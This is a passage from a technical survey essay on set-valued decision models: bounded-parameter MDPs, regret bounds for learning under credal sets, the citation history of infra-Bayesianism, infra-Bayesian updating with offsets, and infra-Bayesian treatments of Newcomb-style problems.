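Merging states into a set-valued process was not new. Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, did it to solve planning problems whose states are combinations of many variables. They group states into blocks, and for each action and each pair of blocks they record the lowest and highest probability of moving from a state in one block to the other:

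$$\Bigl[\min_{x\in B}\sum_{y\in D}P(x,a,y),\ \max_{x\in B}\sum_{y\in D}P(x,a,y)\Bigr].$$

Rewards become intervals in the same way. For the tigers, this again gives the interval from 0.08 to 0.2. The resulting model is a *bounded-parameter MDP*. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, by the same three researchers, cites Satia and Lave, and White and Eldeib, for the wider class of models that includes bounded-parameter MDPs.

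Gelb takes the coarsening as given, whereas Dean and colleagues also search for one. Their algorithm starts with blocks of states whose rewards differ by at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. It then splits any block containing two states that differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in their chance of moving to some block, until no such block remains. It could keep connected and fragmented tigers together at $\varepsilon=0.12$, but would separate them at $\varepsilon=0.10$. The final partition never has more blocks than the smallest partition that merges only states with identical behaviour. It may not be the smallest for the chosen tolerance, and deciding whether a partition of a given size exists is NP-complete.

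*Interval value iteration* solves the merged problem by applying the worst-case recursion and finding each worst case by sorting, as for $L_\infty$ sets. Dean and colleagues prove that the resulting pessimistic policy has the best guaranteed value and achieves at least that value in the original process.

They define the merged model as a family of exact decision processes on the blocks, and note in a footnote that the original process is generally not in the family, although the bounds still apply to it. In the tiger example, the original process is not in the family because every member has one fixed risk for neglected years, while the merged tigers' risk rises from 0.08 to 0.12 to 0.14. Supra-MDPs remove this mismatch by counting every copolicy as part of the hypothesis. The numerical bounds stay the same, as they do for any rectangular set with discounted rewards.

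Intervals can lose information that a convex hull keeps. Suppose a block contains two states. One moves to blocks $C$ and $D$ with probability 1/2 each, and the other moves to $C'$ and $D'$ with probability 1/2 each. The loss is 0 in $C$ and $C'$ and 10 in $D$ and $D'$. The expected loss is 5 from either state, and therefore also 5 for every mixture in the hull. But the intervals allow each of the four blocks any probability from 0 to 1/2, so nature can put 1/2 on $D$ and 1/2 on $D'$, for an expected loss of 10.

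This can make a finer partition worse than a coarse one. If $C$ and $C'$ were a single block, its probability would be exactly 1/2 and the interval model would give the correct cost of 5. With convex hulls, splitting a block never loosens the bounds, because every choice open to nature in the finer model corresponds to one in the coarser model. However, the hull may need a vertex for every merged state, whereas the interval model stores two numbers for each action and pair of blocks.

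Dean and colleagues' prototype produced much smaller models, and larger tolerances shrank them further. The researchers tested it only on toy problems and said the evidence was of questionable value. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) later extended the solution methods to reachability problems, which involve finding the chance of reaching a target.

### What the infra-Bayesian authors cite

Similar mathematics does not show that one field learned from another, but infra-Bayesianism's developers have credited imprecise probability with the general idea of using sets of probabilities. Diffractor's 2020 introduction describes infra-Bayesianism as building on imprecise probability. Kosoy agreed in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, but added that they had read little of that literature when they had the original idea, and had probably heard of it only vaguely. Kosoy described the main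 novelty as the connection to reinforcement learning, alongside some generalisation of the sets themselves.

The 2020 introduction presents the project as a successor to Kosoy's earlier posts on "incomplete models", and the research it discusses comes mostly from learning theory. It calls causal laws "belief functions", a name that researchers on imprecise probability already used for something else, and it calls nature "Murphy", after Murphy's law.

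Later papers use terms closer to those of imprecise probability. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), includes a background section on imprecise probability and uses the terms "credal set" and "lower prevision", Walley's name for a lower expectation. Kosoy studies repeated choices among actions whose credal sets are unknown, which amounts to a supra-MDP with one state, and notes that the problem is also a zero-sum game. Kosoy and Pathak credit Levi and Walley, and Aryal and colleagues list books by both.

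Appel and Kosoy most directly acknowledge robust decision processes, which they name as the basis of their approach in their 2025 paper, citing a recent survey by Marnix Suilen and colleagues. For imprecise probability, they cite a 2014 textbook whose editors include de Cooman and Troffaes, who worked on imprecise Markov chains and decision processes. They also build on a 2021 paper by Yi Tian and colleagues about learning in games, and improve its regret bound. Their 27 references do not include Satia and Lave, White and Eldeib, Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui, or Dean and colleagues.

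They mainly criticise existing work on learning in robust processes for usually centring the credal sets on a known kind of model, such as a simulator, and training the agent on that central model. They want an agent that learns the sets from the real environment.

Gelb's essay compares supra-MDPs with stochastic games and cites work on those games, but describes coarsening without mentioning bounded-parameter MDPs. The two constructions differ mainly in that coarsening uses hulls and bounded-parameter MDPs use intervals, but nothing in these works indicates that the later one came from the earlier. Influence is still possible, since an author can absorb an idea without citing its source, or learn it from a survey or textbook. The citations support only the claim that the infra-Bayesian authors took the credal set from imprecise probability and, by 2025, were deliberately building on robust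 decision processes.

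## Learning which set-valued model holds

Satia and Lave's operator and Gelb's tiger group knew which probabilities were possible. An agent that knows less has to learn while acting which set-valued model holds, and it loses reward through the mistakes it makes in the meantime.

Suppose a mechanic hands an operator a working machine every morning. Running it gently for the day always earns 0.7. Running it hard earns 1 if the machine survives the day and 0 if it breaks. The operator considers two models of the chance that hard running breaks the machine. In the wide model this chance is between 0.1 and 0.4, and in the narrow model it is between 0.1 and 0.2.

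Appel and Kosoy describe such problems as follows. On each round, the agent picks an action $a$, sees an observation $o$ and collects a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. A model $M$ assigns a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations to every action, and the agent starts with a class of models. An environment is *consistent* with $M$ if, after every history, the distribution it uses for each action $a$ belongs to $M(a)$. It may change from round to round and react to the past. The guaranteed reward of an action and the best guarantee under the model are

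$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}E_\mu[r(a,o)],\qquad V^M=\max_a f^M(a).$$

The *maximin regret* after $T$ rounds is the shortfall from the best guarantee in the worst consistent environment:

$$\max_{\theta\text{ consistent with }M}\Bigl(T\,V^M-E_\theta\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Bigr]\Bigr).$$

The operator's best guarantee is 0.7 a day under the wide model, by running the machine gently, and 0.8 a day under the narrow one, by running it hard. Over 1,000 days, an operator who always runs it gently has a regret of 0 under the wide model and 100 under the narrow one. An operator who always runs it hard has a regret of 100 under the wide model and 0 under the narrow one. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of days $T$ under both models.

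### What a friendly environment allows

Judging a learner by worst cases need not make it too cautious. As Appel and Kosoy note, a learner with low regret on every model earns an average close to or above the highest guarantee among the true models. For example, if the machine's chance of breaking is always 0.15, both models are true, and low regret under the narrow one requires earning about 0.8 a day or more. This answers part of the objection to the 1973 max-min operator, who never tried running the machine hard and so never learned whether it was safe.

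The benefit depends on the model class. Running hard would actually earn 0.85 a day here, but an operator whose class contained only the wide model could run gently forever, earn 0.7 and have no regret. Adding narrower models raises the guarantee but gives the operator more models to tell apart.

By contrast, the usual simulator-trained methods for robust processes do not learn which set is true. For example, the designer might assume that the real breakdown chance is within 0.15 of the simulator's 0.25, and the agent then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance. The agent learns the centre of the interval from the simulator and takes the width as given.

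### The trouble with hindsight

A stricter standard compares the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Learners can meet this standard when there are few actions and no states, but *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that in games with states, meeting it can take a number of episodes exponential in the number of steps. The paper's example works like a combination lock. In every episode, the learner makes $H$ binary choices and has a chance of the high reward only if all of them match a secret code. An opponent scrambles the intermediate states at random, so they reveal nothing about the code. With 30 steps there are about a billion codes, and the learner can test only one per episode. The best fixed policy enters the correct code every time, so the learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is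 of the order of $2^H$.

Maximin regret avoids this result because the opponent could also have changed the code in every episode, and then no policy would do better than guessing. The best guarantee is therefore low, and the learner can match it without finding the code.

Under either standard, an irreversible mistake can prevent a learner from achieving low regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses the term "trap" for a class of two environments in which the first move leads permanently to either the best or the worst outcome, and the move that is best in one environment is worst in the other. No policy has low regret in both. The tiger group has a similar problem because it cannot bring the tigers back after testing the effects of neglect. The bounds below avoid traps by assuming that every episode begins afresh.

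### Trading reward for information

To find out how fast regret has to grow, Appel and Kosoy extend a theory that Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for ordinary models. Its central quantity, the *decision-estimation coefficient*, measures how much regret a learner must risk on a round when its forecast may be wrong. The theory measures errors by the squared Hellinger distance, which for distributions over finitely many outcomes is

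$$D^2(\mu,\nu)=1-\sum_o\sqrt{\mu(o)\,\nu(o)}.$$

For credal sets the distance has to be one-sided:

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\ \min_{\nu\in\Phi}\ D(\mu,\nu).$$

The distance from $\Psi$ to $\Phi$ is zero whenever $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$. For hard running, the squared distance from the narrow model to the wide one is 0, and in the other direction it is 0.024, because the wide model allows a breakdown chance of 0.4, which is far from any the narrow model allows. Correspondingly, no record of breakdowns can refute the wide model if the narrow one is true, since every environment consistent with the narrow model is also consistent with the wide one.

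Let $\bar M$ be the learner's current forecast. One version of the coefficient is

$$\min_{p}\ \max_{M}\ E_{a\sim p}\Bigl[V^M-f^{\bar M}(a)-\gamma\,D^2\bigl(\bar M(a)\to M(a)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $p$ is a distribution over actions and $\gamma$ is the amount of regret that one unit of information excuses. Suppose the operator currently forecasts a breakdown chance of 0.35. Running hard then has an expected reward of 0.65, which is 0.05 less than running gently. But the narrow model promises 0.8, and only running hard can test it. The squared distance from the forecast to the narrow model is 0.0143. With $\gamma=100$, the minimum is at a 7% chance of running hard, which costs 0.0035 a day on average. With $\gamma=20$, information excuses less regret, and the operator has to run hard on 35% of days.

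The full algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, obtains a forecast on each round, chooses the distribution over actions that minimises a version of this coefficient, and discards models whose accumulated distance from the forecasts is too large. Appel and Kosoy's version sets $\gamma$ according to a permitted forecasting error $\varepsilon$. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the total squared error of the forecasts grows only logarithmically, regret grows like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

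The upper and lower bounds on regret do not match. If the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, for instance, the upper bound grows like $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound like $T^{1/2}$. Together they still determine which classes are learnable, meaning that regret grows no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. Given a good enough forecaster, a class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$, and no class is learnable if its coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such power.

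### Forecasts from a prediction market

A forecast can agree with a true set-valued model and still be too optimistic. Suppose the narrow model is true and the machine survives 85% of hard days, but the forecast is 90%. The forecast lies inside the model's credal set, so its distance from the model is zero, yet it overstates the reward by 0.05 a day. With ordinary models this error cannot persist, because a forecast close to the true distribution also gives nearly the right expected reward.

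Appel and Kosoy control both kinds of error with an estimator that imitates a prediction market. Each model has a bettor, which starts with some wealth and bets against the forecast when it lies outside the model's credal set. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the forecast overstates the reward. On every round, the estimator sets the forecast so that no outcome can change the bettors' total wealth. The forecasts therefore cannot keep straying from a true model, because that model's bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth in the market.

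With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total squared error relative to a true model is at most $\ln(2n/\delta)$ for a class of $n$ models. For 1,000 models and a 1% chance of failure, this bound is 12.2 for any number of rounds. The total overstatement of reward over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt T$. When the class is infinite, the estimator uses a finite selection of models and slightly enlarges their credal sets. If a model near a selected one is true, the enlarged model is also true, a step that would make no sense for exact distributions.

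### Bandits with credal sets

A *bandit* is a problem without states in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions. The imprecise bandits that Kosoy studied can have infinitely many actions. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Two roads lead from a residential district, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected number of leisure trips is steady, but how they divide between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis therefore specifies the expected total but not how the trips divide.

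Suppose there are 600 leisure trips a day on average. If the lights delay beach drivers by 20 seconds and cinema drivers by 50, the expected total delay could be as high as 30,000 seconds. If they delay both groups by 35 seconds, it is 21,000 however the trips divide between beach and cinema. The best setting also depends on the number of drivers on the crossing road, who wait while the others move. Daily counts give both totals even if the split between beach and cinema never settles. It would be hard to learn to match the best setting in hindsight, because drivers might change their behaviour abruptly when a red light exceeds some length.

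Like standard optimistic bandit algorithms, Kosoy's IUCB acts on the most favourable estimate consistent with the data. The action is good if the estimate is right, and otherwise its outcomes help to correct the estimate. Regret grows like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, provided that each hypothesis constrains the expected outcome by linear equations.

Inequalities can be much harder to learn from than equations. Suppose the actions are the directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, and under the hypothesis with direction $\theta$, action $x$ earns at least $\theta\cdot x$ on average. The best guarantee is 1, at $x=\theta$. The reward can be exactly 0.5 for every direction more than 60 degrees from $\theta$, so comparing these rewards doesn't help the learner find $\theta$. The number of directions the learner may have to try grows exponentially with $d$. With an equation, the average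 reward would be exactly $\theta\cdot x$, so every action would give information about $\theta$.

Kosoy's bound grows with the square of the number of dimensions $Z$ of the hypothesis space. Appel and Kosoy reduced this to $Z$ itself, which is a tenfold improvement with ten unknown parameters:

$$Z^2\Bigl(\tfrac1s+1\Bigr)R\sqrt{WT}\quad\longrightarrow\quad Z\Bigl(\tfrac1s+1\Bigr)R\sqrt{WT}.$$

Here $W$ is the dimension of the space where the constraints take values, and $R$ measures how sensitive the problem is to errors. The number $s$ is the sine of the angle at which the permitted distributions meet the boundary of the set of all distributions. If this angle is small, a slight error in an equation can greatly change the worst case.

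The new bound came without an efficient algorithm. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a polynomial-time learner with $\sqrt T$ regret for a special case in which the action set and the outcome set are both balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. The learner does not have to identify the true equations. If nature produces only some of the outcomes they allow, the learner does not have to find out which others are allowed. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard.

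### Bounds for repeated episodes

Decision processes with states fit the same framework if an action is a policy for a whole episode and the observation is the record of that episode. Tian and colleagues had already found an efficient learner for games in which the opponent's moves are hidden. It estimates the future reward at each state and step, uses a bandit algorithm to choose actions there, and gives recent episodes more weight. It never estimates what the opponent did, so its bound does not depend on how many moves the opponent has. The published bounds for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $T$ episodes are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

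| Work | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$ | efficient |
| Appel and Kosoy | $H(S^3AT)^{1/2}$ | not efficient |

Tian and colleagues' bound takes this form once $T$ is at least $H^3SA$. They allow a total reward of up to $H$ per episode, while Appel and Kosoy in effect limit it to 1. On a common scale, one factor of $H$ disappears from Tian and colleagues' bound, and Appel and Kosoy's bound is smaller only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 20 million episodes for ten states, two actions and ten steps. Without this adjustment, the threshold would be $S^7A/H^6$, or only 20 episodes. For many practical problems, then, Tian and colleagues' bound is better, and it is also the one with a usable algorithm.

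The benchmarks differ too. Liu, Luo and colleagues point out in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) that Appel and Kosoy let nature see the learner's action before choosing, whereas Tian and colleagues' players move simultaneously. Suppose two players each show a coin, and the learner wins 1 if the coins match. With simultaneous moves, the learner can guarantee an average of 0.5 by tossing the coin. If the opponent sees the learner's coin first, the guarantee is 0, so a learner could lose every time and still have no regret by Appel and Kosoy's measure. Their bound therefore suits robust processes in which nature reacts to each action, but does not carry over to simultaneous games.

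The February paper also introduces a stricter benchmark, which limits the opponent to the policies it used. If the machine's breakdown chance is always 0.15, this benchmark is 0.85 a day, even if the rules allowed a breakdown chance of 0.4. Regret measured against this benchmark grows like $\sqrt T$ when the opponent never changes and at most like $T^{2/3}$ for any opponent.

Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt T$, with a factor polynomial in $H$, $S$ and $A$. Liu, Luo and colleagues came closer in November 2026 with *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. They explain why methods that estimate each state's future loss separately tend not to improve on $T^{2/3}$ regret. Suppose a state's loss is 0 for 990,000 episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average never exceeds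 0.01, so in those last episodes, decisions at earlier steps rely on an estimate that is far too low. Averaging over only the last $W$ episodes lets the estimate catch up sooner but makes it noisier. The lag adds roughly $W$ to the regret and the noise adds roughly $T/\sqrt W$, and the two balance at $W=T^{2/3}$.

Their algorithm instead maintains many candidate tables of future losses and coordinates the choices at different states. It achieves $\sqrt T$ regret against any opponent in simultaneous games, even by the stricter benchmark. But the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states in total, five steps and 1,000 episodes, there can be about $10^{37}$ tables. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same guarantee, and Appel and Kosoy's version of the question also appears to be unanswered.

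### A prior over worst cases

All these bounds hold for every model in the class, so they need no prior. Gelb's essays also define an average regret. The agent puts an ordinary probability distribution on the crisp causal laws, computes the regret under each law from that law's worst case, and averages these regrets by probability. A reader objected that this treats ignorance in two different ways, with the choice of law as random but the choice within a law as adversarial. If the true environment is too complicated to be a hypothesis, it is also unclear what could justify exact probabilities for the laws.

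Kosoy replied that the truth may be outside the class while a useful, coarser description of it is inside. One could start with an intractable prior over precise hypotheses that favours simple ones, and replace each hypothesis with a tractable law that it satisfies. The weights carry over to the laws and let the agent take longer to learn complicated ones. If the weighted average regret is 2, the regret under a law with weight 0.01 is at most 200, because regret under a law is never negative. Kosoy added that one could instead use a credal set of priors, which includes both a single prior and the worst case over laws as special cases.

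The reply is more convincing about learning than about belief. The machine's wide and narrow models can both be true, so the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 cannot be the probabilities that each is true. They can be read as how much the agent cares about its regret under each model, or as probabilities derived from more detailed hypotheses.

Pathak had expected the definition to use credal sets differently. In Pathak's proposal, each hypothesis is still an exact environment with its ordinary regret, and a credal set describes the uncertainty about which environment is true. The agent minimises the largest expected regret over that set. This quantity is the Bayesian regret if the set contains a single distribution, and the worst-case regret over environments if it contains all distributions.

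Kosoy objected that the proposal does not address realizability, since the true environment must still be one of the hypotheses. Even a class large enough to contain it might be impossible to learn. Suppose the machine's breakdown chance is 0.1 on half the days and 0.4 on the other half, in an order that nobody can predict. The best policy for that exact environment is fitted to the order and earns 0.8 a day on average. An operator who doesn't know the order earns at most 0.75 a day on average, by always running hard, and so falls short by 0.05 a day forever. Under the wide model, the same operator only has to match 0.7 a day.

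## Updating on evidence and environments that respond to the policy

An agent that fixes its whole policy in advance never has to revise its beliefs, because the policy already covers every observation. Most agents instead update on what they observe and plan again. Both methods lead to the same actions if the agent uses a single distribution and Bayes' rule, but they can lead to different actions if it uses a credal set. The infra-Bayesian remedy requires objects more general than credal sets.

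### A bet that loses its appeal

Ellsberg's urn shows how the two methods differ. Of its 90 balls, 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportion, so the chance $\beta$ of drawing blue lies between 0 and 2/3. As before, with a prize of 1, the lower expectation is 2/3 for a bet on "blue or green" and 1/3 for a bet on "red or green", so an agent that ranks bets by their lower expectations chooses "blue or green".

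After the draw, the agent learns that the ball is not green. Suppose the agent updates by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The chance of blue becomes $\beta/(\tfrac13+\beta)$, which ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. "Blue or green" now guarantees 0 and "red or green" guarantees 1/3, so the agent wants to switch to "red or green". But switching whenever the ball is not green has the same payoffs as holding "red or green" from the start, which the agent had rejected. This conflict between a plan and later choices is called *dynamic inconsistency*.

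The inconsistency can cost the agent money. If a bookmaker charges 0.1 for the switch, the agent pays, and its guarantee, as calculated before the draw, falls from 0.67 to 0.23. An agent that foresees its own switch would pay up to 1/3 not to hear the news. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy attributes the problem to hedging. A maximin policy accepts less in one branch to avoid doing badly in another, and once the agent learns that the other branch did not occur, there seems to be no reason to accept less.

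### Requiring a rectangular set

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), Epstein and Schneider answer by restricting the sets. An agent that ranks options by their lowest expected utility at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. Robust dynamic programming also uses the rectangularity condition.

For the urn, rectangularity means that any permitted chance of green can be combined with any permitted chance of red among the other balls. The original set links the two because the overall chance of red must be 1/3. Without that link, the chance of "not green" and the chance of red given "not green" each range independently from 1/3 to 1. Their product, the chance of red, ranges from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. Before the draw, "blue or green" now guarantees 0 and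 "red or green" guarantees 1/3. The agent prefers "red or green" throughout, so its preferences are consistent, but it no longer has the preference for known odds that the credal set was meant to explain.

Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback in their version of the urn, where the chance of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Enlarging the set of distributions to a rectangular one lowers the guaranteed probability of "blue or green" from 2/3 to 4/9, while that of "red or green" stays at 1/2. They conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings but natural in others, such as a random walk whose chance of moving up lies in the same interval at every step. It is also natural in a supra-MDP with an observed state, but not under the crisp causal law of the biologist who knew that the tigers' extinction risk never changed.

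Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If the agent were going to learn whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular. A designer who relies on this condition therefore has to know what the agent will observe, and when, before choosing the set.

### Carrying the excluded value forward

Kosoy and Appel wanted dynamic consistency without this restriction, and it is the first requirement in Diffractor's introduction. According to the introduction, they could find no good update rule for plain sets of environments. They solved the problem by attaching a number to each distribution.

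An *a-measure* is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda\ge0$ is a scale and $b\ge0$ is an *offset*. It assigns a reward $f$ the value $\lambda E_\mu[f]+b$. For finite problems like the urn, an *infradistribution* is a set of a-measures that assigns $f$ the smallest of its members' values, normalized so that constant rewards of 0 and 1 have the values 0 and 1. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

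Suppose the agent learns that an event has happened. Let $L$ equal 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be the reward in the branches that the news excludes. As Aryal and colleagues write it, the update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \longmapsto\ \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda E_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\bigr).$$

The new measure keeps only the probability in the observed branch, without scaling it back up to 1. The offset increases by the agent's expected payoff in the other branches. In the urn example, green has probability $2/3-\beta$ and both bets pay 1 on it, so the offset is $2/3-\beta$. The table shows the two vertices.

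| Urn | Left on red | Left on blue | Offset | "Blue or green" | "Red or green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blue balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| No green balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Guarantee | | | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The guarantees stay at 2/3 and 1/3, and the agent keeps its bet. Separate Bayesian updates fail because they divide each distribution by its own probability of the news. "Not green" was unlikely if the urn had no blue balls, but after the division that urn counts as much as any other. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the difference in probability as a difference in scale.

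This example needs no rescaling, but the version where the probability of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2 does. In that version, the offsets would make a constant reward of 0 worth 1/6 after the same news. Subtracting 1/6 from every value and dividing by 5/6 changes the guarantees of 2/3 and 1/2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The ranking of the bets stays the same because all their values are rescaled in the same way.

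To see why credal sets are not enough, suppose green pays 1/2 instead of 1. For a bet that pays $r$ on red and $s$ on blue, the guarantee after the news, before rescaling, is

$$\tfrac13 r+\tfrac23\min\bigl(s,\tfrac12\bigr).$$

Raising the payment on blue from 1/2 to 1 does not increase the value, because in the worst urn the extra blue balls are green. With $r=0$, the value therefore stays at 1/3 when the payment on blue doubles. A lower expectation over a credal set would double when the payment doubles, so no credal set over red and blue reproduces these values.

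Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in economics in 1993. They stated it as a way to update a ranking of actions, without using measures and offsets.

### Why excluded branches should count

An agent with Ellsberg's preferences must still consider what green would have paid after learning that the ball is not green, or it cannot carry out all its plans. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) compares two pairs of bets that differ only in whether green pays. In this urn, people typically prefer "blue or green" to "red or green", but prefer red to blue when green pays nothing. After the news that the ball is not green, the choice in both cases is between red and blue. An agent that considers only the remaining payoffs must choose the same colour both times, and so abandons one of its plans.

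Hanany and Klibanoff's own solution keeps credal sets but updates only some of the distributions in them. If the agent may also toss a coin to choose between the bets, one such rule for this urn selects distributions according to what green pays. When green pays 1, it keeps those in which blue is at least as likely as red, and when green pays nothing, it keeps those in which blue is at most as likely as red. Distributions in which the two colours are equally likely belong to both sets, but Hanany and Klibanoff show that adding a third bet as a hedge can leave no distribution that suits both problems. The update therefore has to depend on the choice the agent faced, as it does with offsets.

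Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that there was no inconsistency to repair. A plan covers the contingencies the agent foresees. Someone choosing between the two bets might expect to hear the exact colour, or nothing at all, as well as "green" or "not green". The original choice is then not a plan for hearing "not green", so a different preference after that news need not contradict it. But Hill also proves that an agent that expects to hear only "green" or "not green" must have a rectangular set. A designer who fixes what a machine will observe is in that position, so Hill's result again requires the rectangular set, in which the urn's share of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1.

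A more serious worry is that the updated infradistribution no longer describes the ball. If green pays 1, it ranks bets on red and blue as if blue had probability 2/3. If green pays nothing, it ranks them as if the ball were certainly red, even though the evidence is the same. Kosoy told Filan that the update depends on the agent's utility function and on its policy in the branches that did not happen. The result is therefore better understood as a record of how to continue a plan than as a belief. An agent with enough computing power could avoid updating by choosing a policy at the start and following it, using only credal sets.

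The starting point also matters. Filan asked what someone who adopts infra-Bayesianism in middle age should do. Kosoy tentatively answered that they should act as if they had been infra-Bayesian from birth, taking their earlier choices as given. This makes the rule consistent, but only relative to a starting point that the theory does not independently justify.

### Predictors inside the hypothesis

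Excluded branches matter even more when the environment responds to what the agent would have done in them. In *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for \$100. On tails it pays \$10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. If the agent ignores tails after seeing heads, paying just loses it \$100. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $\tfrac12(-100)+\tfrac12(10{,}000)=4{,}950$ dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero.

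Newcomb's problem has a similar structure. One box visibly contains \$1,000. A closed box contains \$1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent may take the closed box or both. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects, and recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the prediction, and recommends taking only the closed box.

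The difficulty for a learning agent is how to write "the predictor foresees my policy" as a hypothesis, since an environment responds only to past observations and actions. Gelb's essay *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the last part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, does it with a supra-POMDP whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. A *contribution* is a distribution with some probability possibly missing, and the missing part stands for a contradiction. A *supracontribution* is a closed, convex set of contributions that also includes every smaller contribution. It takes the place of the credal set in the transitions, which work as follows:

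1. At the start of an episode, nature chooses any policy as the prediction and stores it in the hidden state.
2. While the agent's actions match the prediction, observations follow the rules of the problem.
3. If an action contradicts the prediction, all the probability in that branch disappears.
4. At the end of the episode, nature chooses a new prediction.

Nature maximizes expected loss, and missing probability adds no loss, so a contradiction never helps nature. The table shows the expected losses, scaled so that the best outcome in each problem has loss 0 and the worst has loss 1.

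| Problem | Policy | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | take one box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newcomb | take both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Blackmail | pay | 0.011 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Blackmail | refuse | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

In the blackmail problem, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner \$1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether the house has termites and can predict whether the owner will pay sends a letter asking for \$1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not. An owner disposed to pay loses \$10,990 on average, compared with \$10,000 for one disposed to refuse. Evidential decision theory still recommends paying, because payment is evidence that the house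 has no termites. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the best policy here, which is to refuse, and also in Newcomb's problem, where it takes one box, and in counterfactual mugging, where it pays.

One possible objection is that the modeller has excluded the unwanted cases by hand. An earlier version was more open to this objection because it sent the agent to a state of infinite utility whenever a prediction failed. Kosoy told Filan that this began as an ad hoc device, and that a transition with no possible outcome expresses the same idea more naturally. A better defence is that if an agent plays such a game repeatedly and its hypothesis class contains this model, low regret requires it to converge to the best policy, without anyone telling it which decision theory to use.

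### Predictions that nobody tests

The construction fails in one version of Newcomb's problem. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts a million in one of them only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. The best policy is to take just the full box, which earns the million. But nature can leave the million out by predicting that the agent would take both boxes. The agent then never sees the box full, so its actions cannot contradict the prediction. Nature can therefore hold every policy to \$1,000 or less, and the model gives the agent no reason to prefer taking one box when it is full.

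*Pseudocausality* is the condition that rules out such cases. Let $\nu^\pi$ be the distribution over histories under policy $\pi$ when the prediction is correct, and let $C_{\pi^*}$ be the set of histories whose actions all agree with policy $\pi^*$. The condition requires an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\operatorname{supp}(\nu^\pi)\subseteq C_{\pi^*}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\pi\text{ is optimal},$$

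where the support, $\operatorname{supp}$, contains the histories that can occur. In other words, a policy may not be worse than $\pi^*$ merely because of what it would do in situations that it never reaches. The transparent problem breaks this rule. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing a full one always finds it empty, and there it can act exactly as an optimal agent would, yet it misses the million.

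Gelb's essay shows that if pseudocausality holds, the smallest worst-case loss in the model approaches the smallest loss in the real problem as the discount factor approaches 1. The condition holds in the other problems above. It also holds if the transparent predictor instead predicts what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, because an agent wrongly expected to take both boxes would see the empty box and could refute the prediction.

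Adding a little noise fixes the failing version. Suppose the box is full by accident in 1% of the episodes in which the predictor would have left it empty. An agent that takes one box when the box is full contradicts a wrong prediction whenever this happens. If nature repeats the wrong prediction, the remaining probability after $n$ episodes is $0.99^n$, which is about 0.37 after 100 episodes and 0.007 after 500. Eventually, nature does better by predicting correctly.

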